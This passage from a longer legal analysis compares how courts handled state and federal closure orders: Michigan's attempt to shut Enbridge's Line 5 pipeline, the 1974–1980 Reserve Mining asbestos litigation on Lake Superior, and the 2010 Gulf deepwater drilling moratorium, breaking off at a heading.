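Both sides had reasons to care whether a state or federal court heard the case. Nessel's claims came from state law: the public trust doctrine, public nuisance and Michigan's environmental protection statute. A state judge had also shown he was willing to halt the pipeline. Enbridge's defense came from federal statutes and a treaty. State judges must apply federal law too, but the only federal court that can directly correct their mistakes on it is the US Supreme Court, which might take years. Truthout's *A Technical Question Before the Supreme Court Could Seal Fate* quotes Justice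 Samuel Alito raising this problem at oral argument. If a state court issued a preliminary injunction against the pipeline, he said, "it could be a long time" before the Supreme Court could review the treaty question.

| Date | Lawsuit | Event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Attorney general's | Nessel sues Enbridge in state court |
| June 2020 | Attorney general's | Judge Jamo halts the pipeline, and later lets it restart |
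| November 2020 | Governor's | State officials sue in state court to enforce the notice, and Enbridge removes the case to federal court |
| November 2020 | Enbridge's | Enbridge sues the officials in federal court |
| November 2021 | Governor's | Judge Jonker refuses to send the case back, and the officials drop it |
| December 2021 | Attorney general's | Enbridge removes the case to federal court |
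| Mid-2022 | Enbridge's | The officials claim immunity from the suit |
| June 2024 | Attorney general's | The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, sends the case back to state court |
| April 2025 | Enbridge's | The Sixth Circuit rejects the immunity claim |
| December 17, 2025 | Enbridge's | Jonker bars the officials from enforcing the notice |
| April 22, 2026 | Attorney general's | The Supreme Court rules that the case belongs in state court |
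| August 28, 2026 | Enbridge's | The officials file their reply brief in the Sixth Circuit |

The governor's suit lasted a year and never got past the question of which court should hear it. Jonker held that it belonged in federal court because it depended on important questions of federal law. The officials then dropped it to support Nessel's case, which was still before a state judge. Fifteen days later, Enbridge removed Nessel's case to federal court as well.

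Enbridge had waited 887 days instead of 30, by the Star-Telegram's count, and had defended the case in state court for several months. Jonker nevertheless excused the delay because he thought the state had dropped one suit and fallen back on the other to gain an unfair advantage. WXPR's *Federal or state?* (2026) reports that Enbridge's lawyer later gave the Supreme Court a different explanation. He said that nobody could be sure in 2019 that the case belonged in federal court, and that this changed when the governor terminated the easement and Canada invoked a treaty.

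The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the excuse. In *Enbridge Energy, LP, et al. v. Dana Nessel*, Sotomayor (2026) wrote that Enbridge had unquestionably missed the deadline, and the Court held that judges cannot extend it for reasons of fairness. One reason she gave was delay, since Congress had wanted courts to settle such threshold questions "early and conclusively". At the argument, she had told Enbridge that it would lose no rights because it could make its case in state court.

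This question alone took four years and four months to settle, from December 2021 to April 2026. For the first two and a half years, Jamo could not have ordered another halt. Nessel's case returned to him after the Sixth Circuit's 2024 ruling, and in August 2025 he refused to pause it while the Supreme Court considered the matter, according to *Enbridge v. Whitmer*, a summary by Flow Water Advocates, which opposes the pipeline.

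Michigan caused some of the delay in Enbridge's own suit. More than a year and a half after Enbridge filed it, the officials argued that the Eleventh Amendment barred it. Courts have long made an exception for suits that ask only for an order stopping state officials from violating federal law, and Jonker let the case go on, as did the Sixth Circuit in April 2025. Whitmer then asked the Supreme Court to hear the immunity question, and in February 2026 Enbridge urged it to refuse, as *Companies Ask High Court To Deny Petition In 2nd Michigan Pipeline Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports.

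The officials also asked Jonker to wait until the state case ended. He refused because he thought he could decide preemption without interpreting state law or resolving disputed facts. He also noted that the suit had been before him for more than five years.

### Whether a closure order is a safety standard

Entergy had relied on field preemption, but Enbridge could cite an express preemption provision. Under the Pipeline Safety Act of 1992, a state authority "may not adopt or continue in force safety standards" for interstate pipelines. Most of the argument has been about what that sentence covers.

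Jonker read "safety standards" broadly. The Act requires the US Secretary of Transportation to set such standards for pipeline design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and replacement, and to protect the environment in doing so. A state order to shut down a pipeline regulates its operation. He added that the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the federal pipeline regulator, can close a pipeline by emergency order when it finds an imminent hazard. Since Congress had given that decision to the federal government, a state could not make it on its own.

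He found support in earlier cases. In 1999 a gasoline pipeline owned by the Olympic company ruptured, killing three people. Seattle, which had another part of the system under its streets, demanded a pressure test, and when Olympic refused, the city told it to suspend operations within sixty days. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2006 that the Act preempted the city's demands. In a 1993 case, Iowa had refused a permit to a pipeline that had already run for 20 years and ordered it to stop. Another federal appeals court held that the Act preempted that order too.

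Michigan's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the 1953 conditions would count as safety standards. Michigan argued that a 1992 statute should not undo a bargain from 1953, but Jonker thought the statute's words "continue in force" showed that Congress meant to displace existing state standards as well as new ones.

The public trust ground was harder to fit into the statute, because the doctrine applies to anything that might harm the lakes, not just pipelines. Jonker looked at how the officials had used it. In their notice, they cited anchor strikes, operator error and the consequences of a spill, and he took this to be the same safety judgment, now based on the public trust doctrine. Unlike Vermont's legislators, Michigan's officials had stated their safety concerns in the order itself.

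That reasoning works well for the claim that the pipeline had become too dangerous, but less well for the claim that the easement was void from the start. Jonker answered that the 1953 finding would have required officials to consider the pipeline's risk to the environment, so enforcing the requirement to make that finding now would be enforcing a safety standard. The State of Michigan's *Reply Brief for Defendants-Appellants* (2026) responds that the requirement applies to the state when it conveys land and gives a pipeline operator no instructions. If the brief is right about Michigan law, Jonker's reading lets a company stay on the lakebed indefinitely under an easement that the state never validly granted. Jonker did not have to decide that point of state law, though he saw some evidence that Michigan had made the finding. The easement recorded the state's opinion that the pipeline would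 benefit all the people of Michigan.

Michigan also argued from the Act's rule that the federal government may not use it to decide a pipeline's location or route. Courts have generally left those decisions to the states. Michigan described its notice as a decision about location because it only required Enbridge to stop occupying a piece of state land. Jonker limited the exception to new pipelines, reasoning that otherwise a state could close any pipeline it considered unsafe and call this a decision about location. Michigan answers that the Act's text does not distinguish between old and new pipelines, and that Line 5 was new when the state set the terms on which it could cross the Straits.

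### The state as landlord

In its appeal, Michigan argues mainly that it acted as a property owner. Congress lets a federal agency grant rights-of-way for natural gas pipelines, but no agency can do so for oil pipelines. An oil company has to negotiate with each landowner or use a state's procedures for compulsory purchase. Michigan reasons that if landowners can refuse consent, they can also give it on conditions and withdraw it when the company breaks them. It says that a farmer with the same contract could have terminated it, and that nothing in the Act suggests Congress wanted to give states fewer property rights than farmers.

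Michigan has useful precedents. Federal law bars local governments from regulating radio emissions from antennas, yet an appeals court in New York held in 2002 that a local body could enforce an emissions limit written into a lease of its own property. The Sixth Circuit followed that reasoning in 2018. Those decisions concerned a different statute, but to rule against Michigan, the judges hearing its appeal will have to explain why a limit on unsupported pipe in an easement should be treated differently from a radio limit in a lease.

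Jonker relied on the Seattle case, where the safety terms were also in an agreement and the court enforced none of them. Michigan argues that the case is different because Seattle was using its permit powers to make new demands of a pipeline that had been in the ground since 1964, whereas Michigan set its terms before anyone built the Straits crossing. A 1987 decision by a federal judge in Minnesota is closer to the Line 5 dispute. A county there had allowed a pipeline onto its land under a 1957 agreement and asked for an injunction because the company had allegedly broken its terms. The judge refused, reasoning that there would be no national standard if every landowner along a pipeline could enforce separate safety standards. This is a serious practical concern, though the ruling was preliminary and does not bind the Sixth Circuit.

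Michigan's landlord argument, which compares the state with private owners, covers only the half of the notice based on breach of contract. Michigan doesn't extend it to the other half because it concedes that only a state can revoke an easement under the public trust doctrine.

Enbridge's reply focuses on Whitmer's purpose. It told the Sixth Circuit in July 2026 that she wants the judges to disregard her safety motives and consider the source of the law she used. Michigan cites Justice Gorsuch's opinion in *Virginia Uranium* and asks whose motive would count, since Whitmer sent the notice but other officials wrote the conditions in 1953.

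The Act does not apply new federal design and construction standards to existing pipelines. Michigan therefore argues, more narrowly, that current federal rules on spans, curvature and coating do not cover the Straits pipes. If the 1953 conditions are void too, neither government has a design standard in force on those three subjects. Enbridge can answer that PHMSA still regulates the line's operation, can close it in an emergency, and has taken no action against it. After the 2018 anchor strike, Congress also required operators in sensitive waters to assess the danger from anchors.

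### Canada, the United States and the 1977 treaty

Jonker's second, independent reason for blocking the notice was that it interfered with foreign policy. Under foreign-affairs preemption, a state measure gives way if it conflicts with the national government's policy toward other countries, even when no statute displaces it. In the leading case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that compelled insurers to disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it conflicted with the president's agreements with European governments, which encouraged voluntary disclosure.

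In a 1977 treaty, the United States and Canada promised that no public authority in either country would impede the flow of oil through pipelines between them. The treaty makes exceptions for emergencies and for neutral regulations by the appropriate authorities. Canada invoked the treaty's dispute procedure over Line 5 in October 2021. The procedure begins with negotiation, after which either country can ask for arbitration. The two countries were still negotiating when Jonker ruled.

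Canada and the United States both filed briefs supporting Enbridge in Jonker's court. Canada argued that the treaty preempted the notice and asked him at least to keep the pipeline open while the two countries negotiated. The United States filed its brief in September 2025, nearly five years after the notice. It agreed that the Pipeline Safety Act preempted the notice. It also said it had a foreign-policy commitment to avoid substantial disruptions to Line 5 and might owe Canada large damages if arbitrators found a breach of the treaty, but it asked Jonker not to interpret the treaty.

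The judge did as it asked. He considered it enough that both countries affected by the order said it conflicted with their policies, and he could find no other case in which every affected country had been so clear. He added that even without an express policy the notice would be preempted, because pipeline safety is not a traditional state responsibility and the order had already disturbed relations with Canada.

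On appeal, Michigan argues that only law can preempt state law, and that a policy stated in a brief is not law. It reads *Garamendi* as an exceptional case in which the state had no serious local interest, whereas Michigan owns the lakebed. It also objects that a court cannot treat the treaty as the source of the policy without deciding what the treaty allows. A group of professors of foreign relations law has filed a brief supporting Michigan. Canada accepts that pipeline operators may have to obtain easements, according to News From The States' *Whitmer attorneys dispute Enbridge argument that Michigan lacks authority* (2026). Even if arbitrators decided that the treaty permits Michigan's notice, Jonker's reasoning could still block the notice for as long as the president's policy stayed the same. That gives the executive branch a great deal of control over whether a state can close a facility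 that a foreign government wants open.

### The position in 2026

Jonker's judgment bars the governor and the natural resources director from enforcing the 2020 notice. They appealed in January 2026, and the two sides exchanged briefs between May and August.

A win for Whitmer would restore a notice that Enbridge has already ignored, with a deadline that passed in 2021, but it would not stop the oil. The officials acknowledge in their reply that Nessel's case is the only one in which any state official is now seeking a remedy. That case is back before Judge Jamo for good. He could still order the line to close under state law, but Enbridge will make the same preemption arguments there.

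The two sides also disagree about the effects of a closure. Jonker accepted that closing four miles of the pipeline would shut all 645. Michigan says that Enbridge could still use parts of the other 641 miles, and that refineries could get the same volume of crude by other means after modest changes, with no material rise in price. No court has tested either claim against evidence, because the rulings so far have been on questions of law.

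On September 9, 2026, almost six years after ordering Enbridge to shut down its pipes in the Straits, Whitmer wrote to the company's chief executive urging him to get the oil out "within months". Enbridge wants to keep the pipes running until it can replace them with one in a tunnel under the lakebed. When it proposed the tunnel in 2018, it hoped to finish in 2024. On July 31, 2026, the Michigan Supreme Court threw out one of the tunnel's permits because state regulators had not properly considered the environmental effects. In November Whitmer directed the state's environmental agency to suspend work on its own tunnel permits, according to FOX 17's *Governor Whitmer directs EGLE to suspend action on Great Lakes Tunnel Project*. Opponents of the pipeline welcomed the closer review, but delaying the tunnel also prolongs the use of the existing pipes unless a court closes them.

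Enbridge itself shut the line down briefly in August 2026 after an unoccupied truck rolled into an excavation in northern Wisconsin, struck the pipe and caused a leak, according to Michigan Public's *Enbridge says Line 5 tunnel facing "significant delay" after court ruling* (2026).

### The Bad River Band in Wisconsin

Enbridge has lost on the merits to another landowner along Line 5, the Bad River Band of Lake Superior Chippewa, whose reservation in northern Wisconsin the pipeline crosses. Enbridge's rights-of-way over some parcels expired in 2013, and the Band, worried about spills, refused to renew them. Enbridge kept operating there too. The Band sued, and in 2022 a federal judge in Madison held that the company was trespassing.

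Enbridge also argued preemption in that case, saying that the Band had refused to renew its easements for safety reasons. The Wisconsin judge replied that the Pipeline Safety Act forbids imposing safety standards, not having safety motives. Jonker distinguished the case because the Band's easements had expired, while Michigan's had no end date. On his view, a landowner can refuse to renew an easement because it fears a spill, but a state cannot end one that is still in force for the same reason. Michigan might have been in a far better position if its officials in 1953 had limited the easement to fifty years.

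The Band won its case but did not get a prompt closure. In 2023 the judge gave Enbridge three years to stop using the pipe on the reservation. On July 30, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Wisconsin, agreed that Enbridge was trespassing on parcels of the reservation and held that it must remove the pipe from them. But the court threw out the deadline and a $5.2 million award to the Band, because the company needed a "reasonable opportunity" to finish a route around the reservation, according to Law360's *Enbridge Loses 7th Circ. Wis. Trespass Row, Gets $5.2M Redo*. The new route is 41 miles long, and the Band's allies and opponents are still fighting over it. In November 2026 the trial judge agreed to take updates on the work (Owens 2026, *Judge Greenlights Line 5 Updates As Reroute Nears End*).

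### A federal order to keep a coal plant open

In another Michigan dispute, the federal government has ordered a plant to stay open. Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to retire its J.H. Campbell coal plant on May 31, 2025, under a plan approved by state regulators. Eight days earlier, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, ordered the plant to remain available for another 90 days. He used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows such orders in an electricity emergency. He issued new orders when the first ran out in August and the second in November. Nessel challenged the orders in the federal appeals court in Washington, arguing that there was no emergency. Courts have difficulty reviewing such short orders in time because the secretary can replace each one before they rule, and the plant has to stay available in the meantime.

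## Reserve Mining, 1974–1980: a closure suspended within days

The governments that sued the Reserve Mining Company over its ore plant on Lake Superior won a court order after a nine-month trial, whereas no court ever ordered Enbridge to obey Michigan's notice. On April 20, 1974, Miles Lord, a federal judge in Minnesota, ordered the company to stop its discharges into the air and water immediately, which meant closing the plant. Two days after the closure, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended his order. In 1977 the company still expected to put waste into the lake until April 1980.

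No one had shown that the waste had made anyone ill, or could show that it was safe. The Eighth Circuit explained how it dealt with this uncertainty in two long opinions, *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974) on the stay and *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) on the appeal itself.

### The plant and its waste

Reserve belonged to two steel companies, Armco and Republic. It mined taconite, a low-grade iron ore, and carried it 47 miles by rail to Silver Bay, on the north shore of Lake Superior. There it crushed the rock, pulled out the iron with magnets and flushed the waste, known as tailings, into the lake at a rate of about 67,000 tons a day. Minnesota had allowed the practice in 1947 because it accepted the company's theory that the tailings would sink into a trough 900 feet deep just offshore.

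About 3,000 people worked at the Silver Bay plant. Reserve had developed Silver Bay and the mining town of Babbitt for its employees and had invested more than $350 million. It supplied roughly two thirds of the iron pellets its owners used.

The United States sued in February 1972, and Minnesota, Wisconsin, Michigan and several environmental groups joined it. The case was about ordinary water pollution until June 1973, when the plaintiffs alleged that the ore contained a mineral much like amosite, a form of asbestos. They said the plant was releasing the mineral's fibers into the air of Silver Bay, and that currents were carrying them to the drinking water of Duluth and other towns. Reserve replied that its mineral was not fibrous and that the tailings mostly stayed in the trough. Lord found against the company on both points, and the appeals court later agreed that some of the fibers were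 not meaningfully distinguishable from amosite.

### What the medical witnesses knew

Irving Selikoff, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, had studied people who worked with asbestos. They died of cancer at three to four times the expected rate, and of lung cancer at five to eight times. Rates were higher even among some who had worked in an asbestos factory for less than three months. The cancers generally took at least 20 years to develop. Neither side disputed that asbestos was dangerous at factory levels, but people around Lake Superior were exposed to much less, and many were swallowing it instead of breathing it.

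A court-appointed statistician estimated that Silver Bay's air held about 0.06 fibers per cubic centimeter, significantly more than St. Paul's but only about an eightieth of the federal workplace limit. Lord gave the comparison with the limit little weight, because the limit was based on experience with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and residents breathed the air around the clock. Researchers had also found mesothelioma, a rare and deadly cancer, in people who had only lived near asbestos mines or factories.

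Arnold Brown, a Mayo Clinic pathologist who served as the court's impartial expert, had little faith in any of the fiber counts. He said a count could be nine times too high or too low. He also said that some level of exposure was probably harmless, but that he did not know what level.

The evidence on drinking water was even weaker, because every study linking asbestos to human disease involved inhaling it. One of the plaintiffs' experts calculated that a Duluth resident swallowed about two thirds as many fibers in 18 years as an asbestos worker did in four. He assumed twice the average concentration that Lord found in the water, so using Lord's figure would reduce the proportion to about one third. An expert for Reserve, using different assumptions, concluded that a resident would have to drink water containing several hundred million fibers per liter for 60 years to match a worker's exposure.

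The court also commissioned its own study. Researchers examined tissue from recently deceased Duluth residents who had drunk the water for at least 15 years, and compared it with tissue from Houston, where the water had no asbestos fibers. They found virtually no fibers that could have come from Reserve. Selikoff had said beforehand that such a result would lead him to think there was no danger so far. Afterward the plaintiffs argued that the samples were too small to be conclusive, and Lord agreed. Brown thought the study showed that there was no emergency, but he still wanted the fibers out of the drinking water.

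Brown had also looked for extra cancers on the north shore and found none that he could attribute to the fibers. This was weak reassurance, because the plant had opened in 1955 and any cancers it caused would have taken at least 20 years to appear, so they would have only begun to appear in about 1975.

### Lord's reasons for closing the plant

Lord found that the discharges "substantially" endangered the health of people in Silver Bay and in the towns that took their drinking water from the western end of the lake. He acknowledged that nobody knew how large the risk was. *Toxic Waters*, a *Resources* article, interprets his ruling as based on the principle that a reasonably possible threat to public health justifies emergency action.

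Lord's second reason was that Reserve had not offered a workable plan to put its tailings on land, though he believed it had the money and engineers to do so. He would have preferred to give the company time to start, but he concluded that it was exposing thousands of people to protect its current profits.

Reserve argued that unemployment would do more harm than the fibers. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), Lord answered that the company could put its employees to work building the new disposal system, and he described the workforce as a hostage. The criticism was fair, as Reserve had known since 1969 that governments wanted the dumping to end. But it did little to help the employees, because Lord could order Reserve to stop discharging but had not ordered it to build anything.

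### The stay

Lord refused to suspend his own order, so Reserve went to the Eighth Circuit. Three of its judges, who were in Springfield, Missouri, for a conference on sentencing, heard the lawyers there on the evening of April 22 and granted a short stay the same day. Lord had issued only a brief opinion by then. His full findings, which ran to 109 pages, came on May 11.

On June 4, after a second hearing, the judges stayed the order for 70 days. They applied the usual four-part test for a stay, but because everyone accepted that closure would be enormously costly, they decided that the outcome should depend on the health question.

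The appeals judges thought Reserve would probably win its appeal on that question. Nobody knew how many fibers people were taking in or how many were safe, so in their view the plaintiffs had not proved a substantial danger. "Unknowns may not be substituted for proof," they wrote. Lord had resolved the doubts in favor of safety, which they considered a policy choice for a legislature.

The judges admitted that the plaintiffs could not have made a stronger case, because the necessary science did not exist. Under their test, a government that wants an immediate closure must prove a substantial danger. If the hazard is poorly understood, that may be impossible until people fall ill.

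The judges expected Reserve to lose on ordinary pollution whether or not the asbestos proved dangerous, and they called the 1947 decision to allow the dumping a "monumental environmental mistake". As a condition of the stay, they gave the company 25 days to produce a plan for ending the dumping. The plaintiffs then had 20 days to comment, and Lord had 15 days to recommend whether the stay should continue.

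Reserve proposed a disposal site called Palisades, which Minnesota opposed. On August 3 Lord rejected the plan as unreasonable and recommended against any further stay. The Eighth Circuit had said its stay depended on an acceptable plan, but on August 28 it extended the stay until the end of the appeal because the two sides were making progress in talks about a site. It also said it had already decided that there was no imminent health hazard.

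### Two refusals and a dissent at the Supreme Court

Minnesota had already asked the Supreme Court to lift the stay. The Court refused on July 9 in a one-sentence order, *Minnesota v. Reserve Mining Co* (1974). After the extension, Minnesota and the United States both applied, and the Court refused again on October 11 in *Minnesota v. Reserve Min. Co* (1974). It did not explain either decision, but in October four justices said that the governments could apply again if the Eighth Circuit had not decided the appeal by January 31, 1975. The Eighth Circuit decided it six weeks after that date.

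Justice William O. Douglas dissented from the second refusal. He thought that where the evidence was so evenly balanced, any doubt "should be resolved in favor of humanity". He accused the appeals court of making profit the measure of the public good.

Douglas also had a narrower legal objection, which I think is harder to answer.

An appeals court normally has to accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and the Eighth Circuit had not said that Lord's were. In its 1975 opinion, the court replied that many of the disputes were about conflicting scientific theories, on which it would be presumptuous for any judge to make conclusive findings. But it generally found no error in Lord's underlying findings, and the two courts mostly disagreed about what to do when the evidence was inconclusive.

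### The full court's ruling of March 1975

Five judges decided the appeal unanimously on March 14, 1975. They upheld Lord's injunction but removed the requirement to stop immediately.

The judges said that when certainty is impossible, a court has to consider both how likely harm is and how bad it would be. They could not say that harm was more likely than not, or predict that cancer rates would rise. But asbestos causes cancer, some of these fibers were effectively asbestos, and the theory that they might hurt people was medically reasonable. This created "a reasonable medical concern for the public health", which was enough to justify a precautionary order.

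This was a change of emphasis from the stay opinion, in which the court had said that a "bare risk of the unknown" could not amount to proof. Judge Myron Bright wrote both opinions. In 1974 he considered whether the evidence justified closing the plant immediately, and he did not change his mind about that in 1975, when he also had to decide whether the evidence justified any order at all.

The federal water pollution statute let the government act against discharges "endangering the health or welfare of persons". The judges held that this wording covered potential harm, and contrasted it with a newer provision that required an "imminent and substantial endangerment". They relied on a dissent by Judge J. Skelly Wright in a case about leaded gasoline, in which he argued that people can be in danger before anyone is injured. The full appeals court in Washington adopted his approach the following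 year.

The judges found other grounds that did not require them to decide about cancer. An 1899 law prohibited dumping refuse in navigable waters without a permit, and Reserve's federal permit covered only navigation. In Silver Bay, the company lacked the air permit and the filters that Minnesota required. The court rejected some of Lord's grounds, including his use of a state asbestos rule, because it read the rule as not covering asbestos that was only a contaminant in iron ore.

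The judges held that Lord had abused his discretion in ordering the closure. They said his word "substantially" measured neither the probability of harm nor its consequences, and that the health effects were unpredictable while the social and economic effects of closure were "clearly predictable". Lord's second reason was much weaker because Reserve had changed its position during the appeal and offered to spend $243 million on land disposal and air filters. The steelworkers' union argued that long unemployment might damage families' health more certainly than the water or the air would, and the judges found this fairly persuasive. They added that Congress usually gave polluting industries time to adjust.

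The Eighth Circuit set different timetables for the water and the air:

- For the lake, Reserve would get a "reasonable time" to agree on a land site with Minnesota and build it. The judges suggested that the state should decide within a year of the final appeal ruling. If the state refused every site that Reserve would accept, the company would have one more year to wind down the plant.
- For the air, where the evidence of danger was stronger, Reserve had to start reducing its emissions immediately. It was to bring the fiber count down to the level of a city such as St. Paul.

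Either side could ask for a different timetable if new medical evidence appeared. The court also told Lord to make sure the affected towns kept receiving the filtered water the Army Corps of Engineers was supplying.

### Five more years

Lord called the parties to a hearing the next day, where he and some of the plaintiffs' lawyers suggested that the dumping might now continue for seven to ten years. The appeals court declared the hearing void and said it had not authorized any unnecessary delay. In January 1976 it removed Lord from the case for bias and deliberate disregard of its ruling, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976).

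His replacement, Edward Devitt, faced the situation the appeals court had planned for, because Reserve and Minnesota still had not agreed on a site. Reserve wanted Milepost 7, and the state preferred Milepost 20, which was farther away. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976), Devitt declined to choose between the sites and ordered an end to the dumping. The appeals court upheld a July 7, 1977 deadline for stopping, which would apply unless the parties settled the site dispute first, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976).

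Reserve then won the dispute over the site in the state courts. In January 1977, a trial court ordered state agencies to issue permits for Milepost 7, and the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled on their appeals on April 8 in *Reserve Mining Co. v. Herbst* (1977). With the permits on the way, none of the governments objected to giving Reserve time to build. The company said that if it could start by August 1, 1977, its discharges into the lake would end completely by April 15, 1980, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in *United States v. Reserve Min. Co* (1977). Resources' *Last Milepost in the Taconite Case* also gave 1980 as the expected end of the dumping.

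On that schedule, the discharge would continue for five days short of six years after Lord's order. At full production, Reserve would have added about 147 million tons of tailings to the lake in that period, at 67,000 tons a day. In 1974 Reserve had estimated it would need three and a half to five years to switch to land disposal. The dispute over where to put the tailings took up much of the additional time.

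### Whether the stay was justified

The case for the stay is strongest on the evidence the judges had in 1974. The best direct test of the drinking water had found almost nothing, and the impartial expert saw no emergency. Closing the plant would have put about 3,000 people out of work in towns that existed because of it. Cheaper measures, such as filtering the water, could reduce the risk during the appeal. By 1977 Duluth had a permanent filtration plant, which substantially reduced the hazard.

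The stay may also have helped to produce a solution. Five years of conferences and lawsuits had failed to move the tailings onto land, but within months of Lord's order the company offered to spend $243 million to do it. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the two-day closure, the conditions on the stay, or the judges' warning that Reserve would probably lose on pollution anyway.

One argument against the stay is that "imminent" is a poor test for a disease that takes 20 years to appear. The harm is decades away on any given day, so a court can always allow a little more exposure. Filtered water also did not protect the people breathing the air in Silver Bay, where the court itself thought the danger was greater.

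The judges' demand for probabilities also worked against the public. Suppose 100,000 people drank the water, and six more years of it raised each person's lifetime chance of cancer by one in a thousand. That would mean about 100 extra cases. If the increase were one in a million, there would probably be none. No witness could say which figure was closer, but anyone could count the jobs at stake. A court that weighs only what it can measure will usually keep the plant open, leaving residents to bear the risk that the judges are wrong.

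Reserve also had an incentive to delay. Closing the plant would have cost less if the company had prepared a land site earlier, so its failure to do so strengthened the argument for a stay. The Eighth Circuit tried to address this by attaching conditions to the stay, but extended it after the first plan failed.

Later writers have paid more attention to the 1975 ruling than to the stay. Shimomura's 2008 Japanese research note, *リザーブ・マイニング（Reserve Mining）事件*, treats the case as a prototype for regulating chemical threats to health, because the court chose prevention before the harm was fully proved. That describes the legal principle fairly, but the ruling's timetable was weaker. It set a firm limit only if Minnesota and Reserve failed to agree on a site. If they agreed, the dumping could continue for as long as construction reasonably took.

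## The Gulf drilling moratorium of 2010: a federal safety order blocked for weak reasons

The federal government halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in May 2010. No state was involved, so the companies that sued could not argue preemption, and Congress had plainly given the Interior Department power to suspend offshore drilling. A federal judge still blocked the order 25 days after the department issued it, because officials had not explained why it needed to cover every deepwater rig. The injunction put no rigs back to work, unlike the stay in the Reserve Mining case, which had let a plant run for years. Within three weeks of the ruling, the department imposed the same halt again, with fuller reasons.

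### The blowout and the halt

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the floating drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave a well that BP had drilled 52 miles offshore in almost 5,000 feet of water. Oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the wellhead, should have sealed the well but failed. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured from the seabed for almost three months.

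On April 30 the president asked Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, to report within 30 days on what extra precautions offshore drilling needed. Salazar reported on May 27 and the next day issued a one-page memorandum suspending the drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific for six months. His offshore regulator then defined deepwater as depths over 500 feet. The order stopped work on 33 wells and froze new applications in an area with roughly 4,500 active leases, as Southwick (2013) recounts in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*. Companies could still produce oil from existing wells.

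Salazar relied on the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which allows a suspension if there is a threat of "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm" to life, property or the environment. Because of the "or", the harm does not have to be immediate. Interior's regulations also allow a suspension while companies install safety equipment.

### What the experts had endorsed

The department claimed in the report's executive summary that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of the seven and three other consulted experts supported the safety measures in the body of the report but said publicly that they disagreed with a blanket six-month halt. The draft they had reviewed proposed a six-month halt only for exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. The broader halt appeared only in the executive summary, and the experts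 said officials had added it after their final review.

White House officials had changed the report after the peer review, which created the misleading impression. Interior's inspector general later investigated but did not attribute wrongdoing to the department.

An agency may reject its experts' advice if it admits doing so and explains why. The Interior Department instead claimed expert support it did not have, which gave the judge a reason to distrust the rest of its account. The experts' draft also showed that a narrower halt was available.

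### The lawsuit and the injunction

Hornbeck Offshore Services ran supply vessels and did not drill wells itself, but it had contracts with nearly all the operators of the 33 wells. It sued on June 7, 2010, with about 40 other companies, and several environmental groups joined the case on the government's side. Judge Martin Feldman of the federal district court in New Orleans held a hearing on June 21 and granted a preliminary injunction the next day. His reasons are in Feldman (2010), *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*.

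A judge who reviews an agency decision under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard asks whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the obvious alternatives and rationally connected the facts to its choice. He may not substitute his own judgment for the agency's. He must also review the decision on the record the agency had when it acted, so government lawyers cannot save a poorly justified order by offering better reasons in court.

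Feldman accepted that the report supported stronger safety rules, but he could not connect its findings to "the immense scope of the moratorium". The report treated drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water as more difficult and never mentioned 500 feet. Government lawyers pointed to an industry presentation showing that rigs standing on the seabed work in up to 500 feet of water, while deeper water requires floating rigs, which are riskier. That was a sensible reason for the moratorium's 500-foot threshold, but Salazar had not given it in his memorandum.

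The government also cited tests of shear rams, the blades in a blowout preventer that cut through the drill pipe to close the well. In one study, the rams failed on three of six rigs. In another, they could not cut 7.5 percent of 214 pipe samples below a certain pressure. Feldman found it incomprehensible that these results could show a general problem at 500 feet. He was probably too dismissive. A blowout preventer is the last defense against a spill, so failures on half the rigs in a study are a reason to worry about the others, though Salazar had not made that argument either.

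Most of the permitted rigs had passed an inspection after the accident, and the report did not analyze the danger from the 33 wells. Judge Feldman saw no sign that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met the new safety requirements, although the regulations let him suspend part of a lease. Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" In 2019 the FAA grounded every Boeing 737 MAX, and that order stood.

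On irreparable harm, Feldman found that the companies had already lost contracts and would lose more, and that rigs would leave for other parts of the world. He wrote that only a rationally justified suspension could outweigh such losses. His view of the merits therefore largely settled the public interest question too, and he did not separately weigh the harm a second blowout would do. He also criticized the government for assuming that every rig presented an "imminent danger", although the statute required only a serious threat.

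### No drilling during the injunction

Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that he would issue a new order "in the coming days". His department told the 33 operators that the suspension no longer had legal effect, and it told its own staff not to enforce it. But when asked at a meeting with the industry on June 28 whether drilling could resume, an assistant secretary replied that Interior intended to issue a second moratorium. James Noe, an executive at the drilling company Hercules Offshore, took this to mean that companies should not spend money on restarting.

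No company began deepwater drilling after Feldman's injunction. He later wrote in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2011) that this was undisputed. Enbridge could defy Michigan's order by continuing to pump oil, but a drilling company in the Gulf would have had to pay to restart a rig that it might have to stop again within weeks.

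The government then asked the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, to stay the injunction. The judges refused on July 8 by two votes to one. According to the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010), they saw no irreparable harm to the government because there was no indication that drilling was likely to resume. They invited the government to apply again if drilling resumed. Salazar's promise of a new order had kept the rigs idle, so the government did not need the stay.

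### The order of July 12

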